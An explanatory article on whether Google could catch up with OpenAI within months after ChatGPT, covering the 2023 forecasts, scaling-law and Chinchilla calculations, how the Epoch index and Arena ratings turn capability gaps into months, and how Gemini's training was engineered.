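# Can a large technology firm catch up with a leading AI lab within months? Google and OpenAI after 2023

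## Google, OpenAI and the argument of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google, which is owned by Alphabet, had spent about a decade on AI research and had published some of the central ideas behind ChatGPT, but it had no comparable product open to the public. During 2023, some investors and analysts, as well as Google's own executives, argued that Google would catch up, and some of them expected this within months. They based their argument on what they thought was needed to build such a system and how much of it Google had.

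### What goes into a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Developers set those numbers by training, which has two stages, beginning with a long one called pre-training. The computer works through a huge collection of documents. At each position, it compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the numbers so that this token would have scored slightly higher. The remaining error is called the loss. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT, on public internet data and data it had licensed. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4, this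 data included wrong solutions to maths problems as well as right ones. After pre-training alone, a model continues text, and its reply to a question may be far from what the user wanted.

Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a separate network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them, and then trained the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. This use of rankings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

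Pre-training and post-training improve a model in different ways. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pre-training and that RLHF did not improve them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, GPT-4 did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5 before post-training, but much better after it. A rival could therefore catch up in one stage and still trail in the other.

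Training consumes compute, meaning calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The reason people in 2023 set so much store by it is a regularity known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it in this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute spent on training and L is the final loss. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to models already trained. Since b is negative, loss falls towards a floor of c as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and predicted the final loss accurately. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, though the model fell below the forecast on the easiest group. This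 result is encouraging for a firm with many chips, because it suggests the firm can work out beforehand how much more spending will improve its model. But the curve described models that OpenAI had trained by one method, and a laboratory with other data and methods would have to fit its own.

Loss means little to a user, so developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4% on MMLU and GPT-3.5 a score of 70.0%. Among the earlier language models it lists that were not tuned for the test, the best was U-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM, with 70.7%. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and PaLM 26.2%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-4 scored 87.5% and PaLM 85.1%. Google's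 published models of the time trailed GPT-4 by about 2 to 41 percentage points on these tests, but Google may have had better models that it had not published.

### From ChatGPT to Gemini

The design that all these models share, the transformer, came from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and all eight authors did the work at Google Brain or Google Research. Earlier networks for language mostly read a sentence in order, so a computer had to finish one position before it could start the next. In a transformer, each position draws directly on the others through "attention", a weighted sum whose weights the network computes. This lets the computer process all positions at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The larger of the paper's two main models trained in three and a half days on eight chips,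 using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German and French. Google published the method openly, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, whose "T" stands for "transformer".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*) as a free research preview. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 2022) reported more than a million users after six days, and *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) put the figure at 100 million after two months. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public.

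Search brought in more than $160 billion for Alphabet in 2022, about 60% of its revenue, and a program that answers questions directly looked like a threat to it. In December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed the story on 22 December. According to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned to work on*, also drawing on the Times, managers were moving staff from several departments to new AI products in the run-up to a conference in May. Alphabet also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, later denied that he had ever issued a code red, though he told the Times that he had been asking teams to move with urgency. Whatever the label, investors were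 nervous: by Kahn's account, Alphabet's shares fell 12% between ChatGPT's release and New Year's Day. (Three years later it was OpenAI's turn. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red over Google's progress, as Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, reported.)

Microsoft put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023 and began building its technology into the search engine Bing. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March (Willison, 2023). The time GPT-4 took to develop matters for any estimate of how many months a competitor would need to catch up. OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of the new system, fixing bugs it found, and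 had then spent six months aligning GPT-4, that is, making it more truthful, easier to steer and less likely to produce harmful material. The accompanying report limited what competitors could learn, because OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and how the dataset was constructed, citing safety and "the competitive landscape".

Google next reorganised its AI research. It had two leading groups: Google Brain, within Google Research in California, and DeepMind in London, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. In *Google DeepMind*, their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to combine the two groups' talent with Google's computing resources and so "significantly accelerate" progress. Pichai made Jeff Dean chief scientist, and Dean's first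 large project would be a series of multimodal models, able to handle images and other material as well as text. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, wrote that the work called for greater speed, better execution and simpler decision-making. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind.

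Three weeks later Pichai named the model the new unit was working on, Gemini. Axios' *Google debuts latest AI model, updated chatbot, Pixel devices* (2023) covered the announcements of 10 May at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. PaLM 2 was ready for use that day and now powered Bard. Gemini, its successor, was "still in training", according to Google's (2023) summary of Pichai's speech, and would come out in several sizes after fine-tuning and safety tests. Pichai gave no date. Google's own tests put PaLM 2 ahead of GPT-4 on some reasoning, mathematics and translation benchmarks, but Kahn noted that some outside evaluators could not reproduce the results. Most people who followed the contest saw Gemini as the real test of whether Google could catch up.

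### The argument for a fast catch-up

The optimists' case, put as a series of premises, runs like this:

1. Google has more compute than OpenAI.
2. Google has better data.
3. Google has the researchers it needs, or can hire them.
4. Compute, data and researchers are what produce a leading model.
5. Google can turn them into a leading model within months.

If all five points hold, Google catches up within months. People who made the case in 2023 tended to argue for one or two of them and assume the rest.

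Patel and Nishball (2023), chip industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year. Commenting on their article, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called computing power a key driver of AI progress and compared Google's $118 billion in cash with the $10 billion that OpenAI had raised in January.

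Gaurav Gupta of the investment firm Lightspeed made the data argument in the interview *Despite a rocky start, Google's A.I. chatbot Bard could beat out Microsoft's* (Sraders, 2023). He pointed out that Google had every query ever typed into its search engine, knew which sources people trusted, and could draw on YouTube for video. He rated LaMDA among the best models that had ever existed. He thought the researchers at Google and in the Microsoft camp were roughly comparable in talent, which is a weaker claim than the premise needs. He expected both sides to release better models every six months and stay about level, but he expected Google to win because it could put its model in front of more people. Wesley Chan, a former Google employee turned investor, told the same magazine that he could imagine Google leapfrogging OpenAI a little, and then some other very rich company surprising them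 both.

The boldest timetable came in June 2023 on the business podcast All-In, where one speaker predicted that Google would beat GPT-4 and talked of getting it done within six months. He thought nobody was better at indexing and understanding information, and he pointed to Google's advertising network. In January, according to Business Insider, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had made nearly the opposite forecast on the same podcast, picking Google Search as the year's biggest business loser. Hassabis based his own forecast on a research idea rather than Google's existing assets. In an interview that June, he said that Gemini would be more capable than the system behind ChatGPT because his team was adding techniques from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he also knew what was in training. Slashdot's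 *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT* carried extracts from the interview.

The premises about chips, data and researchers concern what Google had. Outsiders could check them, at least roughly, and the doubters of 2023 disputed little of this. The premise about data was the weakest of the three, because search queries are not conversations with a chatbot, and Kahn observed that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI a big head start in dialogues to train on. Most of the dispute was about the last two premises, which concern whether those resources were enough to make a leading model and how fast Google could make one.

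The SemiAnalysis forecast prompted doubts about whether the inputs are enough. Altman dismissed it on social media, joking that Google had got the analysts to publish its internal marketing chart. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*, found a commenter on the forum Hacker News more persuasive. The commenter wrote that the training process and the quality of the data also mattered, and wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 on actual tasks before believing anything. Another critic, quoted by Business Insider, objected that five times the compute was "not necessarily correlated to quality". A Google researcher had already gone further, arguing in a leaked memo that open-source developers would outcompete both companies. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

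Other critics accepted that Google could build the model but doubted that it would move quickly. Richard Kramer of the research firm Arete told Kahn that Google had many built-in advantages but was not pursuing them as aggressively as it could, partly because its divisions worked in isolation. Former employees complained of red tape. Google also stood to lose more money than OpenAI from a change to single written answers, which leave less room for advertisements than a page of links. Caution about harm slowed it too. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research at Google, said that letting people mass-produce AI text without controls would not be responsible (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Even Patel and Nishball, who were as confident about Google's hardware as anyone, left open whether it had "the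 stomach" to release such models without weakening them to protect its business.

The forecasters also meant different things by catching up. Gupta was thinking of winning users, Patel and Nishball of the amount of computation used in training, and the speaker on All-In of having a better system in practice. Google could succeed by one of these measures in 2023 and fail by another.

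## How to measure a lead in months

Even when people talk only about the quality of the two companies' models, "Google caught up with OpenAI" can mean four different things:

- Google publishes test scores as good as those of OpenAI's model.
- Google has an equally good model that the public can use.
- Google's model becomes the best in the world.
- Google's model stays the best for some time.

These events can happen far apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scores 126.19. The first Google model on Epoch's list to beat that was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scores 127.17 and came out 14 months after GPT-4. (The list has no score for Ultra, the largest version of Gemini 1.0, so Google may have passed GPT-4 earlier.) OpenAI had released GPT-4o,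 which scores 128.80, the day before. Google first reached the top of the index in late March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two years after GPT-4, and OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April. If a lead has to last a month to count, Google had not yet held one when Epoch's data ended in August 2026.

A model can also score well before the public can use it. On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's new model had scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google was then offering Argon only to selected users. Four weeks later, its next model, Carbon, entered a new version of the index in first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon, too, was available only to selected users.

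The answer also depends on the measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Argon 166 points on the ECI, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but below GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So in the same autumn, Argon had reached parity with OpenAI's best model on one index and trailed it on another. Parity means being as capable as the leader's current best model. The lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches a given level of capability, and measuring it in months requires a scale that stays usable as models improve.

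### How the Epoch index works

Any single benchmark separates models well only for a while, because early models all score near zero on a hard one and later models all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch built the ECI on it. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. This is a possible conflict of interest when the index is used to judge Google, although the code is public.

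The method assumes that a model m taking a benchmark b will get roughly this score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and a model three units above it about 95%. Two more units would add less than five percentage points because the benchmark has become too easy for the model.

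Ho and colleagues estimated capability, difficulty and slope from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program started with all capabilities and difficulties at zero and adjusted them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models even if they have no test in common. If models A and B both have scores on a mathematics test, and B and C both have scores on an older reading test, then B links A to C.

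The resulting numbers have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 155 has no meaning on its own, but a gap of ten points should represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Some come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, and Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It has less protection against developers who tune their models to the benchmarks.

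A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. A company that matches its rival on the ECI could still be well behind in programming, which many paying customers want.

### From points to months

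To turn a gap in points into time, one divides it by the rate at which the best score has been rising. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The formula is simple:

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

For example, Epoch AI's table from the middle of 2026 lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, at 155.07 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, at 161.29. The gap is 6.2 points, or about 5.3 months at a rate of 14 points a year (12 × 6.2 ÷ 14).

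The estimate is less precise than its decimal suggests. Epoch's interval is 152.53 to 163.00 for the Gemini model and 158.43 to 170.30 for the OpenAI model, so the two intervals overlap. At the extremes, Google might have been about four months ahead or fifteen months behind. Neither extreme is likely, since both estimates would have to be far off in opposite directions, but "about five months" really means "probably behind, by some months".

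The 5.3 months is how long the best score usually takes to rise by 6.2 points. Google's lag is shorter when calculated from the release dates in the same table. The best score first passed 155.07 on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later, so Google was then two weeks behind. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, Google's best model was at a level its rivals had reached 11 weeks earlier. The estimate based on the trend is longer because the leaders had gained more than five points in those 11 weeks, nearly twice the usual pace.

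Google's next large model, Argon, was out by 30 September, 160 days (5.3 months) after GPT-5.5 Pro, and scored clearly higher, with 166 points. That interval matches the trend, though partly by luck, since Argon overshot the target by four points or more and few people could use it. Still, converting points into months seems a reasonable guide to how much work remains for a follower, but a poor guide to how old the follower's technology is.

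The rate depends on the period. Epoch's September analysis gives 6 points a year for models before the reasoning era. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April 2024 and found about 8 points a year before and 15 after. At 6 or 8 points a year, the gap of 6.2 points would have equaled nine to twelve months. The same deficit in points therefore represents much more time in 2023 than in 2026, and applying today's rate to the first Gemini would make Google look closer than it was.

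### How long leads last

In mid-2026 Epoch AI published a study of how long each model had stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the next longest lead, at 98 days. The lead had changed hands 17 times by July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
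|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Claude 3 Opus, the model that displaced GPT-4, came from Anthropic, a start-up with a small fraction of Google's resources. Forecasters who expected in 2023 that another company would quickly catch OpenAI were right, if a year counts as quick, but most of them had picked the wrong company. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI before Google did, which weakens the argument from chips and money.

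The Decoder's news report on the study, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, suggested that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both may well be true. A company that sets out to match the current leader will usually find a different model in first place within two months, long before it could train a large model of its own.

Epoch's median of seven weeks understates how long OpenAI stayed in first place, because it counts each model separately and a company can replace its own. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which replaced it, kept the company in first place for a combined 194 days. OpenAI models also led for 216 days in 2025, from o3 in April until Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November.

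Epoch also treated any increase in the score as a change of leader. In its September data, Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 by 0.32 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a challenger's uncertainty interval had to lie entirely above GPT-4's, no model passed GPT-4 until OpenAI's own o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. That test is stricter than most statisticians would demand, and Epoch expects that requiring statistical significance would lengthen several leads only moderately. But it suggests that "about a year" is more likely to be a low estimate of GPT-4's lead than a high one.

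### Ratings from people's votes

The ECI leaves out one popular kind of evidence, people's preferences between models, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by these preferences. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The visitor learns which models they were only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

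Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. It looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, and Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It then stretches the ratings to resemble those of chess players, which Arena describes as "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess scale, model A beats model B with this probability:

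P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The formula uses 400 because Arpad Elo, who devised the chess system, wanted a lead of 200 points to mean winning about three games in four, according to lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). A lead of 25 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0625)), or about 54%, so if 100 people compared two such models, the stronger one would be expected to win about 54 votes.

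According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's best model in early 2023 had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117. By the formula, OpenAI's model would have won about 77% of votes between the two. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. With a 13-point lead over OpenAI, Google would win 52% of votes between the two, a difference few users would notice.

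The ECI ranked the two companies in the opposite order that month. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly three points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a lead of about two and a half months at the usual rate of progress. This doesn't contradict the Arena ranking, because benchmarks test for correct answers to hard problems, while most Arena visitors ask about whatever is on their minds and may prefer the answer that reads better.

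Arena ratings also convert poorly into months because the judges change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied rising standards among people who judge models. It used Arena's votes because many of the models there stay fixed while a changing public judges them over many months. Stanford HAI mentions another problem that Singh and colleagues raised in 2025. Developers who can try several variants on the site before choosing one, and who receive more of its data, may be adapting their models to Arena's voters in particular.

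### What the dates and scores miss

All of these lags are measured between release dates, and a release date is partly a business decision. OpenAI spent six months working on GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it. A rival that skipped such work could start later and release an equal model on the same day, and the measured lag would be zero. Sources can also disagree about when a model was released. Stanford HAI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, Epoch AI's September list gives 31 March, and an older Epoch AI list gives 9 April. Since o3 overtook it on 16 April, Google's first stay at the top lasted 22, 16 or 7 days, depending on the source.

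Unreleased models rarely appear in the rankings. Epoch's mid-2026 table includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, but has no ECI score for it. Arena lets developers test unfinished models under codenames, but according to its *FAQ*, a score joins the public leaderboard only if the model meets the developer's criteria for release and Arena's own rules. Outsiders can therefore measure the gap between two labs' products, but the gap between their internal systems, which is what people were guessing about in 2023, could be larger or smaller.

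Scores from different versions of an index cannot be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page shows that Argon's 53 is from version 4.3.2 of its index, which has ten tests. Carbon's 59 is from version 5, which has nine, so the six-point difference does not measure a month's progress. Arena's rating of the same model can also change over time. It rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,201 late that year, but the model's rating is 1,322 in the history that Stanford HAI used.

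The ECI moves less, but Epoch refits the whole scale whenever new results come in, and small shifts can change who was ahead. Gemini 3 Pro is two points above GPT-5.2 in the older list, but slightly behind it in both later ones. In the mid-2026 study, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 is ahead and had been since its release on 9 June. In the worked example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro now stand at 154.61 and 161.71, a gap of 7.1 points or 6.1 months, and their intervals, which Epoch gives there at 90%, no longer overlap. Combining Gemini's score from one table with OpenAI's from the other would give a gap of 6.6 or 6.7 points, neither of which Epoch measured.

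## Computing power: what more chips can and cannot buy

OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 gives some support to the optimists who expected Google's chips to help it catch up. But OpenAI did not publish the law's constants, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how much an extra data centre would improve a model. For that, they can turn to a 2022 formula whose constants are public.

### From calculation to error

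Engineers call the adjustable numbers in a model its parameters. The compute needed for training depends on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it reads:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

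With a fixed budget, a laboratory can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. More compute can remove only the reducible error, which is the sum of these two extra errors.

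The team found that most large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60.0%. According to a later version of the formula, using fewer parameters and more text removed roughly a tenth of the reducible error without extra chips, about as much as doubling the compute would have done.

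### What five times the compute buys

To find the best split for any budget, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the value of N at which the loss is lowest. There, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. It follows that N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), and that the reducible error shrinks in proportion to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The answer now depends only on α and β, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, fitted the formula again and got clearly different constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the constants differed because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The 2022 constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio the DeepMind team used to train Chinchilla.

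With the 2022 fit (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), the exponent is −0.155, so five times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 5^(−0.155), or 0.78, a fall of 22%. With the correction (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the exponent is −0.178 and the fall is 25%. The table starts from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and assumes the best split between model size and training data at each level of compute.

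| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 208 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 456 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens |
| Best model at five times that | 434 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.04 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens |
| Reducible error, before and after | 0.129, 0.100 | 0.083, 0.062 |
| Total loss, before and after | 1.822, 1.794 | 1.900, 1.879 |

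The total loss falls by less than 2%, because most of it is error that no model can remove. A drop this small can still matter, since Chinchilla gained 7.6 points on MMLU over Gopher with a smaller proportional cut in reducible error. But the returns diminish quickly. Halving the reducible error would take 49 times the compute by the corrected constants and 88 times by the original ones. A firm that spends five times as much on a run also needs more than twice as much text, which chips cannot supply.

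These numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The formula was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens. By the rule above, each took at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/400 of the compute used for GPT-4. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the loss of larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened. The formula's advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust, mainly because α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant.

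Companies also deliberately depart from the best split between model size and training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. A firm with hundreds of millions of users may therefore accept a slightly worse model for the same training budget. The formula also covers only pre-training, not post-training.

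### The forecast for Gemini

In August 2023, Patel and Nishball forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's compute by the end of the year and wrote that it had a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. By the formula, 20 times the compute would remove 37% to 41% of the reducible error.

Their article opens with a much larger gap in compute, from Google's own history. Shortly before the Covid pandemic, Google published a chatbot model, Meena, and boasted that it was larger than OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained on more text. Meena had taken 14 times as much compute as GPT-2. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which by the analysts' count took over 4,000 times as much as Meena. A jump of that size would remove about three-quarters of the reducible error. A fivefold lead helps, but a rival could cancel it with better data or a better method.

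Nobody outside Google can be sure whether the forecast came true, because Google has not published the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra or the compute it used. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table gives no compute estimates for the Gemini models either. Five times GPT-4's compute would be about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that mark among those with an Epoch estimate is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, 14 months after the date in the forecast. Google more likely fell short, because passing the mark on time would have put it more than a year ahead in compute of every other company with an estimate, yet no Google model on Epoch's list beat GPT-4 until May 2024.

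The analysts' comparison of chips had another weakness, which was that it left out the chips that trained the first Gemini models. It charted Google's purchases of one new chip, the TPUv5. TPUs (Tensor Processing Units) are AI chips that Google designs for itself. The analysts excluded Google's existing TPUv4 chips and the TPUv5e, a smaller version of the TPUv5, to show that Google would be far ahead even without them. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, lists TPUv4 and TPUv5e as the chips used to train the first Gemini models, with Ultra trained on TPUv4.

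### One calculation on thousands of chips

A firm that owns enough chips for a large training run must also be able to use them together. In the usual method, which Google used for Gemini, all the chips work in step. Each chip computes its share of a small adjustment to the model, and the chips exchange results before starting the next adjustment. One faulty chip can therefore hold up all the others.

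Google groups TPUv4 chips into SuperPods of 4,096. Within each pod, an optical switch connects blocks of 64 chips and can rearrange them in about ten seconds. Google kept a few blocks per pod in reserve so that it could replace broken ones or do maintenance during the training run. Ultra was too big to train in one pod or even one data centre, so Google connected pods in several data centres over its own network. It split the model across the chips within each pod and the training data across pods.

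Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. If each chip broke down once in ten years on average, a pod of 4,096 would have a breakdown about every 21 hours, and ten pods about every two hours. Engineers usually guard against this by saving the model to storage at intervals and returning to the last saved copy after a fault, which loses the work done since. Google found this too wasteful at Ultra's scale, so it kept several live copies of the model in memory and recovered from an intact one.

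Google measures the result as "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps. For its largest job, goodput rose from 85% to 97%. The same chips did 14% more useful work per day, enough to shorten a 100-day run to 88 days. The main benefit was faster training, because by the scaling formula 14% more compute lowers the reducible error by only about 2%.

A faulty chip may return a wrong number without reporting an error, and the number then spreads into the model. Such "silent data corruption" is extremely rare on any one chip, but Google expected it to affect Gemini's training every week or two. Its engineers built the system so that the same inputs always produced exactly the same outputs. When they suspected a chip, they could replay the calculation and see where the results differed. They also tested idle machines to find bad chips before using them.

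This part of the optimists' case has held up. Google had trained large models on its own chips for years, and a newcomer with as many chips would probably have used them less effectively. But such engineering experience only makes training runs cheaper and more reliable, and doesn't help a firm choose what to train.

### The shortest possible catch-up

Extra chips speed up the small experiments involved in building a model, because a lab can run many at once. They also shorten the main training run, until failures and communication between chips cancel the benefit of adding more. They help much less with writing software, working out why a run went wrong, or having people examine what the finished model does.

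The table gives a rough minimum for a firm that has already installed its chips and has a working training system. The ranges are estimates based on what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about their schedules, and the low ends assume that nothing goes wrong.

| Stage | What is known | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and small trials | Google chose Gemini's mixture of data by training smaller models on different mixtures | 2–4 |
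| Main pre-training run | Gemini Pro took "a matter of weeks" on a fraction of Ultra's resources | 2–4 |
| Post-training and safety testing | OpenAI spent six months on this for GPT-4 | 2–6 |
| Total | | 6–14 |

Google's record fits this range. It published Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, just under nine months after GPT-4 came out and seven and a half months after the merger that created Google DeepMind. Gemini was already in training by 10 May. Google could therefore have met the prediction, made on All-In in June, that it would beat GPT-4 within six months, but only because most of the work was under way. If Google had started from nothing in June, even the fastest schedule in the table would have taken all six months.

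A firm can start work on its next model before finishing the current one. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2023, more than three months before Gemini 1.0 appeared, that Google had already begun training Gemini's successor. A firm can also improve an existing model by repeating only the post-training. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within four and a half months, from December 2025 to April 2026, which is too little time for each to have gone through every stage after the previous one was finished. A follower with a good base model can therefore close part of a gap in weeks, but one whose base model is too weak has to start again from the first stage in the table.

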